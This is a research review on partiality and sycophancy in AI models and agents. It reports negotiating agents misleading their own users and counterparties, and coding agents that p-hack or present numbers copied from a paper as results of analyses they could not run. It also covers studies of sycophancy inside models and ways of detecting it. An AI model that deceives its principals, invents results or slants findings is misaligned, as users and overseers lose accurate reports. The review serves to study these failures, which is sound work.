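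Other evidence shows models favoring the person they represent. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult a simulated user, who also had to approve the deal. With the user present, the agent's side earned 13.7% more on average, though Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 1.7% was not significant. A user who only said things like "I'll leave it to you" brought no gain, so the extra money depended on what users told their agents.

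Agents misled or improperly pressed the other party about twice as often when a user was present, and the increase persisted even when the user was passive. One agent threatened to turn to other buyers who did not exist. Agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of games. They misreported offers (one told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48), claimed to have made counteroffers they had never sent, or invented deadlines. This figure can't be compared with games in which the agent had no user. Neither kind of misconduct was related to how well the agent's side did.

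A consistent bias toward either person would not explain these results. Agents bargain harder for a principal who gives them guidance, and they sometimes give in to a counterparty who presses them. An agent that invents a deadline to hurry its own user may be trying to close the deal more than to please anyone, or it may have lost track of the negotiation. Pan and colleagues did not separate deliberate deception from error.

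These experiments measure what agents do more than what they believe, since an agent that gives away the seller's minimum has the correct figure. Their realism is limited because the other party was always a model. Li also works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents for disputes over bills and subscriptions. But loyalty and honesty may compete during training. Li and Shi cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a technical report that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, and found that this had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

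### What does the model say after it has argued?

To find out whether arguing for a side changes a model's beliefs, researchers have to question it afterward. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, about a statistical topic. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin's leadership by answering four questions on seven-point scales.

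The larger of two studies had 900 runs. In some, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to take a given side, and in others they told it that it could choose but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The averages below are in standard deviations of all the ratings, and positive numbers are more favourable to Putin.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
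| Control | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the position its essay argued, even when it had no choice about which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues note that the shifts are much larger than those in similar human experiments, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the shifts are measured in standard deviations. If GPT-4o gave nearly the same rating every time it wrote a given kind of essay, even a small change on the seven-point scale would equal many standard deviations.

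The shift may also have little to do with taking a side. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues found that an essay affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it, and they argue that the model was responding to text in the conversation and had no commitment to its own argument. Lehr and colleagues answer in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that new data refute this. The effect of choice gives them some support, because it remained after they accounted for essay quality. Still, text can have a large effect by itself. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 changed its stated belief up to 72.7% of the time when someone else tried to persuade it with relevant facts.

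Lehr and colleagues asked for an opinion of a politician, which has no right answer. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) instead asked models to estimate their chance of winning a debate. They assigned ten models to opposite sides of debates on six policy motions and collected the estimates privately after each of three speeches. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides ended at 75% or higher.

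Some of that confidence could reflect a belief that the opponent was a weaker debater. The researchers therefore also had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. Because the two sides' true chances must add up to 100%, the average estimates give a measure of partiality:

partiality = 2 × average estimate of own chance − 100%

| Debates against a copy | Average after first speech | Average after last speech | Partiality after last speech |
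|---|---|---|---|
| Told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 50 points |
| Also told that the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 14 points |

For comparison, the Bonn interns who could earn €5 for accuracy differed by 16 points in how likely they thought it was that Hans had taken the money. The models' 50 points is a much larger figure, but it comes from forecasts of victory, not judgements about who is right. A debater who thinks the case is weak may still expect to win on the strength of the speeches.

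Even so, the debating models resemble human advocates in two ways. Each side overrated its chances, and an explicit correction reduced the bias, but estimates then rose again from 50%. College debaters in an earlier study cited by Prasad and Nguyen gave themselves an average 65% chance of winning, close to the models' first estimates against a copy of themselves.

Human and model advocates differ most clearly in how they treat the other side's evidence. The Bonn interns came to favour their side mainly by thinking less of the opposing evidence. No study here asked models to rate each piece of evidence before and after representing someone, but the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment were more receptive to a challenge when it targeted their own assigned view. A model may also switch sides partway through the assignment, whereas Spamann's students kept arguing the side they drew.

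Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a model represents one party to a factual dispute and then gives a sincere probability that the party is right. To run it on the carpet case, an experimenter would have an assistant read the whole file and write the tenant's letter in half the runs and the landlord's in the other half, then ask it how likely it is that the stain predates the tenancy. In further runs, the assistant would read the same letters but be told that someone else wrote them. If a letter shifted the estimate equally whether or not the assistant had written it, representing a party would not be the cause, and the tenant could shift her assistant's estimate against her by pasting in the landlord's reply.

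## Do AI research assistants slant results toward what the user hopes to find?

AI research assistants often slant their conclusions when a user tells them to. It is less clear whether they do so when they only know what someone hopes or believes. Only an unrequested slant would count as partiality, because an order to favour a hypothesis is like the tenant's request for a one-sided letter.

Data analysis is a good place to look for partiality. A user's hope about a dataset, unlike their account of a quarrel, is not evidence about the facts, so an impartial assistant should give the same answer when an experimenter supplies the same files but states a different hope. When the assistant is a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, experimenters can also read its plan, its programs, all its estimates and its final write-up to find the step where a slant came in. A coding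 agent is a language model that can open files, write and run programs, and use the output to decide what to do next.

### Trying analyses until one works

Few questions about data have only one reasonable analysis. Suppose the letting agency has records of 400 past tenancies and would like to charge dog owners more. It asks an agent whether dog owners lose part of their deposits more often than other tenants. Here are three defensible ways to find out, with invented figures:

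| Analysis | Dog owners who lost money | Other tenants who lost money | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deduction, all flats | 24 of 120 (20%) | 42 of 280 (15%) | 0.22 |
| Deductions over £100, all flats | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 22 of 280 (7.9%) | 0.14 |
| Deductions over £100, carpeted flats | 13 of 80 (16.3%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 0.03 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if dogs made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. An agent that settles on an analysis of carpeted flats can report a significant result and justify the choice by saying that dogs mostly damage carpets. An agent working for a tenants' group could stop after the first analysis, report no significant difference, and say that it used all the data.

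Specification search, a common form of "p-hacking", means trying defensible analyses until one gives the wanted result. The 0.03 is misleading because it is the best of three attempts. If dogs made no difference and an agent ran ten independent tests, the chance that at least one would be significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Ten analyses of the same records overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but there may be thousands to choose from. The documentation for *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying such searches, describes an artificial dataset with no real effect, where 1,268 of 25,920 defensible analyses were significant. A program that changed one choice at a time and tried at most 60 analyses found a significant result in 48% of fresh datasets of the same kind, typically in about a second.

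Using a model to label data gives researchers still more choices. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) points out that researchers can keep adjusting the prompt or the output format until they get the result they want.

### Told to favour a hypothesis

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two agents survey data that 73 human research teams had already analysed. The agents had to test the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each carried out the whole project 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. The second began by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis. The third told it to explore "alternative analytically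 defensible approaches" and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Neutral | Told that it believes the hypothesis | Told to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: significantly negative estimates | 18.7% | no detectable change | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs that concluded in favour | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: significantly negative estimates | 23.4% | no detectable change | 24.7% |
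| Codex: runs that concluded in favour | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

When told to favour the hypothesis, Claude Code reversed its usual conclusion, even though about three quarters of its estimates still did not significantly support it. Someone who compared only the estimates would have thought the instruction had almost no effect.

A slant can therefore enter an analysis in three places:

- **The estimate.** The agent chooses which records to use, how to measure things and which statistical model to fit. Restricting the dog analysis to carpeted flats is a choice of this kind.
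- **The decision rule.** The agent decides what pattern of estimates would count as support, for example whether one significant result out of three is enough.
- **The written conclusion.** The agent may write that dogs damage flats even though the results failed its own rule.

Missing decision rules explain little of the reversal, though Alizadeh and colleagues attribute it mainly to them. In the neutral runs, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated a rule in advance, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the instruction, only 8 did. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule supported the hypothesis, and only 2 of the 9 without one did. At those rates, dropping three more rules would have produced about 3 favourable conclusions, rather than the 18 observed. Under the instruction, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also supported the hypothesis.

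In some of those runs, the assistant loosened its decision rule. In one, it decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 estimates pointing in the right direction was enough. In another, the test it had planned was not significant, and it used a loose count instead. The slant therefore entered through both the decision rule and the written conclusion.

The estimates may have shifted a little too. Codex's share of significantly positive estimates, which count against the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices, but steering Codex toward the hypothesis would reduce contrary results. The fall could also be chance, since there were 20 runs per prompt and the margins of error overlap.

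Human researchers also show a gap between estimates and conclusions. Among the 73 human teams, the share of estimates that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

### The same order in politer words

Whether an agent obeys an instruction to slant results depends partly on the wording. The *p-hacking-skills* documentation summarises an experiment by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), who ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analysed data from four published papers that had found no effect. When the researchers openly asked for significant results, both agents refused and called the request misconduct. When they instead asked for an "upper-bound" estimate, telling the agents to explore alternatives and report the most significant one, both complied and wrote programs that tried combinations of analysis choices and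 ranked the results by significance.

The documentation treats the two requests as identical, which is a little unfair to the agents. A user can legitimately ask how large an effect could look under the most favourable analysis, as long as the result isn't presented as an ordinary finding. The same documentation recommends computing this upper bound and labelling it as the product of a search. Either way, the agents were following instructions, so the experiment shows how easily a user can get slanted results but not whether the agents would slant them without being asked.

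### Filling in results that do not exist

A companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that had a known answer to aim for. The researchers had Claude Code and Codex, running slightly older models, rerun the original analyses from 54 published papers. Of the 221 tasks, 10 were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to say so. The researchers then repeated the tests with a copy of each paper in the folder, and again with both the paper and a nudge to explore alternative approaches and select results that "most closely align" with the paper's.

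| Correct answers | Code and data only | With the paper | With the paper and the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, impossible tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

Under the nudge, overall accuracy held steady for Claude Code and rose for Codex, largely because Codex gave up less often. Codex produced no answer to 17.8% of the tasks when it had only the code and data, but to only 0.5% under the nudge. Overall accuracy is a poor test for a slant here. The benchmark includes only results that the original materials either reproduce or clearly cannot, so an agent that simply aims for the published number will be right on most tasks.

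Each agent attempted the 10 impossible tasks three times under the nudge. Claude Code gave invented results in 9 of its 30 attempts, and Codex in 12. They took numbers from the paper and presented them as the output of an analysis they could not have run.

Adding the nudge to the paper made only Codex less accurate, although Alizadeh and colleagues blame the nudge. Claude Code's accuracy had already fallen to 63.3% with the paper alone, and it was slightly higher with the nudge. Seeing the expected answer was therefore enough to lower Claude Code's accuracy, without any instruction to match it. Showing the assistant that answer is closer to revealing what the user hopes to find than to ordering it. But Claude Code could also have been taking a shortcut, since copying a number from the paper finishes the task whether or not the result pleases anyone.

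### Told only what to believe

In the immigration study, telling the agents that they believed the hypothesis had little effect. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents, a slight move away from the hypothesis. Conclusions supporting the hypothesis became a little more common, but the increase could be due to chance.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a much larger effect. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, four questions that have divided researchers:

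- how immigration changes public backing for the welfare state
- whether drinking coffee is good or bad for people
- whether teenagers' mental health depends on their use of social media
- whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight

For each question, 20 agents had one belief and 20 had the opposing one, each described in a short paragraph. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, seeing all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 analyses to report.

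On all four questions, the agents' reported results differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. The agents' results also looked far more certain than the humans'. The gap in the z-statistic (an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty) was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any connection with attitudes to welfare, the two groups of agents still differed by 0.008, down from 0.020.

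Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked an analysis to report. In one case, two agents both found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views took this as evidence for its view, while the one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and set out to control for them. That suspicion was reasonable, but an analyst who has it only about unwelcome results will end up with a biased answer. The Bonn interns did something similar when they marked down the other side's evidence.

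Readers of the finished reports would have had trouble spotting the problem. A separate AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and Miao and colleagues based their comparisons on those 137. Human experts checked a sample of 40 reports, and a majority of them passed 31, though the experts often disagreed with one another.

Three differences could explain why the two studies disagree about immigration. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, so the same tilt would look about half as large in the Alizadeh study. Miao and colleagues also made every agent search through 100 analyses and report only one, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced, which would hide any slant in the choice of a headline result. Finally, the studies used different models. Gunsilius,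 Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) report in *Inference After Coding Agents* that the newest models seem to resist this kind of steering.

In both experiments the belief belonged to the agent and not to its user, so neither quite tests partiality. An agent told that it is an anti-immigration researcher may be playing a role, and playing it well includes reproducing that researcher's blind spots. Evidence on whether agents slant results toward what a real user hopes to find is mostly anecdotal. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, writes that in several trials Claude Code seemed to be "guessing what I wanted to hear" and misread basic results in a provocative way. He suspects that the wording of the prompt matters but calls this a hunch. An agent that tends to report striking findings, whatever the user hopes for, would give the same impression.

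### Replaying the agent

A liking for striking findings can be measured, because an experimenter can reset an agent and run it again on different data, which is impossible with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result, and to correct the p-value accordingly. Their method, selective replay, works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, chooses an analysis and reports its p-value, p.
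2. The researcher draws many smaller random samples from the same data, without repeating any record, since an agent might notice duplicates and behave differently.
3. The researcher runs the agent's original program on each sample. Samples where the program gives a p-value of p or less are "favourable", and the others are "unfavourable".
4. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and one of the samples, and chooses its own analysis. The researcher repeats this on many samples of both kinds.
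5. After committing to an analysis, each copy compares it with the original and reports whether the two match.
6. The researcher works out how often the copies chose the original analysis on favourable samples (F) and on unfavourable ones (U).

The corrected p-value is then:

corrected p = p × F ÷ [p × F + (1 − p) × U]

Suppose the letting agency's agent reported the carpeted-flats result with p = 0.03, and in replays it chooses that analysis on 80% of favourable samples and 30% of unfavourable ones. Bayes' rule gives a corrected figure of 0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.291), or 0.076, which is no longer significant. If dogs made no difference, a p-value of 0.03 or less would turn up in 3% of datasets. But the agent chooses this analysis more often when the sample is favourable, so such p-values make up 7.6% of the cases in which it reports the analysis. If it had chosen the analysis equally often on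 both kinds of sample, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03. Gunsilius and colleagues call the ratio of the corrected figure to the original the selection multiplier, which here is about 2.5.

Researchers tested four leading agents on simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a valid test of a fixed hypothesis would do so 5% of the time. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Selective replay brought the rates close to 5%. Some agents had tried to correct for searching through multiple analyses, but this did not solve the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on what they had seen in the data.

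Results on real data were mixed. On data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna wrote that it was limiting its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

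The method requires the agent to choose the same analysis fairly often, or there will be too few matches to count. The agent must also describe its work accurately, which the agents that invented results for missing data did not do. It must be about as selective on small samples as on the full dataset. The user must settle on the prompt before seeing any results. If the agency reads the first answer and says "try again with just the carpeted flats", the agency is doing part of the searching, and replaying the agent will not reveal that part.

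Selective replay also measures a different fault from partiality. It keeps the prompt fixed and varies the data, so it detects an agent that chases significant results no matter who the user is. Suppose an agent always restricted the analysis to carpeted flats when a landlord asked and never did so when a tenant asked. Its choice would not depend on the data, so its multiplier would be one in both cases. To catch that agent, an experimenter would have to keep the records fixed and change the hope stated in the prompt, from "we expect dogs to be a problem" to "we expect dogs to be harmless".

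## Does the model misjudge the evidence or only misreport it?

If a research agent's findings changed with the hopes its user stated, that would show it was partial, but not whether it had misread the data or had read the data correctly and reported something more welcome. Most of the evidence on this question comes from simpler cases, in which a user states a mistaken opinion and the model adopts it. In these cases, the opinion usually seems to change the answer while the model is working it out, and researchers have found few signs that the model first reaches the right answer and then hides it. It is unclear whether the same is true when a user states no opinion but has a stake in the finding, like a tenant who uploads documents from a dispute and asks who is right.

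### Three explanations for one reply

Suppose the assistant tells the tenant there is a 65% chance that the stain predates her tenancy, but when it reads the same file for the landlord, it tells him the chance is 50%. At least three things could explain the difference.

One possibility is misreading, where the assistant weighs the evidence differently depending on who asks. When the tenant asks, it gives more weight to the blurred photograph and less to the inventory, as in a human coherence shift. The 65% is then its real estimate, and it would give the same figure in a note that the tenant could never read.

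Another possibility is that the assistant's real estimate is the same in both conversations, say 57%, but it misreports the figure to favor whoever will read it. If so, the model still holds the 57% estimate, and an experimenter should be able to recover it, either by convincing the assistant that the tenant won't see the answer or by finding it in the model's internal activity.

The assistant may also form no judgement separate from its choice of what to write. A program that continues text may produce "65%" just because that kind of figure tends to follow a tenant's complaint, and there would then be no truer figure to recover. In that case, the assistant's comments on the photograph and the inventory might not fit its estimate, and reordering the documents might change the estimate as easily as changing the user.

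A private answer can expose misreporting, but it can't show whether the model misread the evidence or never formed a separate judgement, because in both cases the private answer would be as slanted as the public one. The two cases differ in whether the verdict depends on the evidence. A model that misreads the evidence bases its verdict on the photograph and the inventory, so its ratings of them should shift too, and the verdict should follow from those ratings.

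Asking the assistant to "tell me honestly" might get the tenant a better estimate if it is misreporting the evidence. The request is unlikely to help if the assistant is misjudging the evidence, because it is already reporting its actual estimate.

### What training rewards

Companies usually train an assistant by having people compare pairs of replies. A second program, called a preference model, learns from these comparisons to predict which reply people will like. The company then uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to adjust the assistant toward replies that the preference model scores highly. The score depends on the reply and not on how the assistant arrived at it. If siding with the tenant scores well, an assistant that misread the inventory earns the same reward as one that knowingly ignored it.

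In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for a reward of this kind in Anthropic's data on which replies people prefer. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, such as friendliness, truthfulness and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using those labels predicted the preferred reply correctly 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

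They then wrote messages in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. The preference model behind Claude 2 chose a convincing reply that agreed with the user over a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") 95% of the time. This may reflect a preference for explanations as much as for agreement. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually chose it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose agreement 45% of the time.

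Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeing reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, and each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. So when they chose wrongly, it was probably more because they were fooled than because they were flattered. Raters who are easily fooled reward a model for arguing well for whatever the user believes. A model could earn that reward by misjudging the evidence or by arguing against its own judgement.

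Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present when it began. Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier stages of training contributed, including pretraining, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. Pretraining could easily produce a model that forms no judgement separate from what it reports. Friends often take each other's side in human writing, and a model can learn to follow a complaint with sympathy without assessing the complaint.

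An assistant has to take its user's word for many things, such as what a file contains or where a pain is. Training that rewards a model for using such information may also cause misreading, by teaching the model to give the user's claims too much weight. Misreporting is most likely when a model can identify the true answer and predict that the user won't welcome it, and when training has rewarded welcome answers more.

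Reinforcement learning can also change the reasons a model gives. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small Llama model to behave in ways that its later written instructions forbade. In its written reasoning, the model increasingly distorted those instructions to justify the behavior it had learned.

### Following an opinion through the layers

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers that the model holds for every word, and the numbers after the last layer determine the next word. Researchers can therefore take the numbers from an earlier layer and see which answer the model would give if it skipped the remaining layers.

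*When Truth Is Overridden* used this method on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. The model saw each question either alone or after a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was always wrong. At each layer, the researchers turned the raw scores of the four options into a number between 0 and 1:

score of an option = (its raw score − lowest raw score) ÷ (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

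If the raw scores for A, B, C and D are 2, 6, 1 and 5, then A gets 0.2, B gets 1, C gets 0 and D gets 0.8.

Neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. The results for prompts with and without the user's opinion separated at around layers 16 to 19. The model came to favour the right answer when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer when it did. In the second case, the right answer never built up a strong lead. This counts against the idea that the model judges correctly and only misreports its judgement. It also fits poorly with the paper's title, which implies that a correct judgement is overridden.

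Seven models agreed with users' wrong opinions on 63.7% of questions on average. The opinions did not cause all of that agreement, because the figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, sometimes by picking the same option. The models agreed more often when a user who claimed some expertise said "I believe" than when the wording was "they believe", about a third person with the same expertise. All seven models showed this difference, which averaged 13.6% (presumably percentage points). The two wordings affected the model's internal activity differently only from about layer 24, where "I believe" disturbed it more.

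To test for cause and effect, the researchers copied a layer's activity from the version without an opinion into the version with one. Agreement with the user fell by 36%. The reverse swap raised agreement to 47% on questions where the user had stated no opinion. But they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last, and swapping activity there comes close to swapping the answer itself. It shows little about where the change began. (The paper also places the largest internal difference at layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another.)

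Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, later made the same kind of swap at every layer. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on their own but wrongly after the user gave an opinion. To compare this with a change of answer that had nothing to do with the user's opinion, they also used a version that left out the opinion and exchanged the letters of two options. If helium, the correct answer, moved from D to B, a model answering correctly would switch from D to B.

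In Llama 3.1 8B, copying activity from the original question into the version with swapped letters made no difference until layer 17, so the model apparently looks up its answer from that layer on. In the version with the opinion, copying began to restore the right answer at about layer 12, so the opinion had already affected the model's processing before it looked up an answer.

Chen and colleagues traced the effect of the user's opinion to a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another's. Disabling those heads removed most of the agreement with the user and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. The heads that later retrieved the answer carried the correct answer when the user stated no opinion, and the user's wrong answer when the user stated one. This suggests that the opinion changes which answer the model retrieves,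 rather than making it misreport a correct answer it has already retrieved.

The same early heads still had the most effect when the user described the wrong answer without naming it (hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element"), and eight of the ten most important heads were unchanged. Only four were unchanged when the user just said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Several of the heads that replaced the others strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer as the model abandoned it, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer.

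That is the closest these studies come to showing misreporting, but it still falls some way short. The model's first answer is in the conversation, so an attention head could carry that answer without the model still judging it correct. Pandey found attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying, and makes a stronger claim in the title of a 2026 paper, *LLMs know they're wrong and agree anyway*. Chen and colleagues reply that Pandey found those heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably respond to whether a statement is true rather than to what the user thinks.

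These experiments used small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights (adjustable numbers), and the users had opinions but nothing to gain. A model may process an opinion, such as "I believe the stain was there," differently from a role that gives the user a stake, such as "I am the tenant."

### When the user will never see the answer

Comparing the answers a model gives privately with those it gives to the user tests misreporting more directly, and the method works on large commercial models. Shapira and colleagues gave four 2026 models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, questions they could answer correctly, along with the user's mistaken belief about the answer. In half the runs, the model was told that the user would see its answer and could respond. In the other half, it was told that only an independent grader would see it. The user's belief shifted the models toward the wrong answer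 by about the same amount in both conditions.

The models knew who would read their answers and could act on that knowledge. The researchers checked this with direct questions and with a side task in which one choice earned points only if the reply reached the user.

This is fairly good evidence against a model that calculates what will please its reader, but weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing. An assistant trained by talking to users may go on agreeing with them even when they won't see its answer. Both versions of the prompt also said that only correctness would count toward the score, which may have weakened any effort to please in the public version too.

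Other results from the same study suggest that the models treated the user's claim as evidence but weighed it badly. They followed an outside source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, which suggests that they took reliability into account. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the professor, whereas a model seeking the user's approval would have sided with the user.

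The smaller models in *When Truth Is Overridden* did not make such distinctions. Their agreement changed by no more than 4.4% depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. Some small, older models may therefore be more likely than recent commercial ones to lack a separate judgement.

Shapira and colleagues also searched two small models for the weights that make them agree with mistaken users. Out of billions, they picked 1,000 whose removal should reduce this agreement, and set them to zero. Agreement fell, and general ability hardly changed. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts and textbooks, including when the correction was right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights it picked were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search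 with fresh examples. Agreeing with mistaken users and accepting claims from reliable sources therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

We would expect the shared part if the model misreads the evidence by processing a user's claim like any other information but counting it too heavily. The result may not extend to partiality. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same weights produce inflated praise or excessive support for a user's moral views, and siding with a user in a dispute may be more like those behaviours than like accepting a wrong answer in chemistry.

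### Can researchers see the verdict before the reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the answer is already settled, the reasoning only defends it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to detect this using probes. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something about a model, such as whether it is about to change its answer, from the numbers the model computes as it runs.

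The researchers asked three small models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer already filled in as if the model had written it, or a label hidden in the formatting. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "aligned" if it would have given that answer anyway, and "resistant" if it kept its own answer despite the hint. For the expert and formatting hints, they excluded cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

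Before a model wrote any reasoning, the probes could partly predict which responses would be motivated. They rated a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen other case 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Once the reasoning was complete, the probes were better at telling motivated responses from aligned ones than GPT-5 nano was after reading all of it, although the advantage was small for Llama.

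In one test with an expert's hint, a probe was 99% accurate at identifying the hinted option at the start of the model's reasoning. Its accuracy fell nearly to chance in the middle and rose to 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

A probe can show that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it. Yellow fingers help predict who will get lung cancer, because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers doesn't prevent the cancer. The probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it. They may also have detected something other than a motive, such as doubt. A model switches answers more easily when it is unsure, so a probe that detected only doubt would predict switches quite well.

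The word "motivated" also goes beyond what the experiment measured, which was a change of answer. An expert's suggestion is evidence, and a model that doesn't know the answer may be right to follow it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes found help cause the switch. Their results are a reason to distrust written reasoning as a record of how a model decided, but an answer that is largely settled early is consistent with all three explanations.

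Studies of models' reasoning give mixed results. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used internal activity at the end of each sentence to estimate how strongly a model was leaning toward the user's wrong answer. The estimates accounted for 48% of the variation in that leaning in the smallest model and 74% in the best case. For one model, Falcon-H1R, the text of the reasoning was a better guide to its sycophancy than the internal activity, so a model's leaning can show in what it writes.

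In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models answered questions from documents supplied with the prompt. Their beliefs before and after written reasoning were highly correlated, which the paper takes as a sign of rationalisation. But a model that had judged correctly at the start would also have no reason to change its belief. A second document that only paraphrased the first was often nearly as persuasive as an independent one, and a model was more likely to keep its earlier belief when the documents supporting it came first. These results are more telling, because they suggest that the models responded to the amount and order of the text more than to the strength of the evidence.

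A model can also read the evidence correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model that had to check whether another agent had moved a database correctly and could inspect the result for itself. With no other information, it confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. After a false "expert" warning, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it. In the tenant's case, the equivalent would be an assistant that describes the photograph and the inventory accurately but draws the wrong conclusion from them. Checking its description of the documents would not expose the slant.

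### Models without a side to favour

People's motives change how they rate arguments. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, asked whether prompts that change people's ratings in this way also change models' ratings. They repeated four political studies from 2013 to 2016, with 8,558 participants in total, on ten models from five companies. The models got no persona, only the information and questions that people had received. One study described an American energy law and told some participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation. Among the human participants, this had led people to follow their party more closely.

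The models did not reproduce the human pattern. For each study, Pate and colleagues ranked the conditions by support for the policy and compared the models' ranking with the human one. On their measure, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models' averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, and the best single result was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. Asking the models for reasons before the answer did not help, and neither did giving them demographic profiles in one of the studies.

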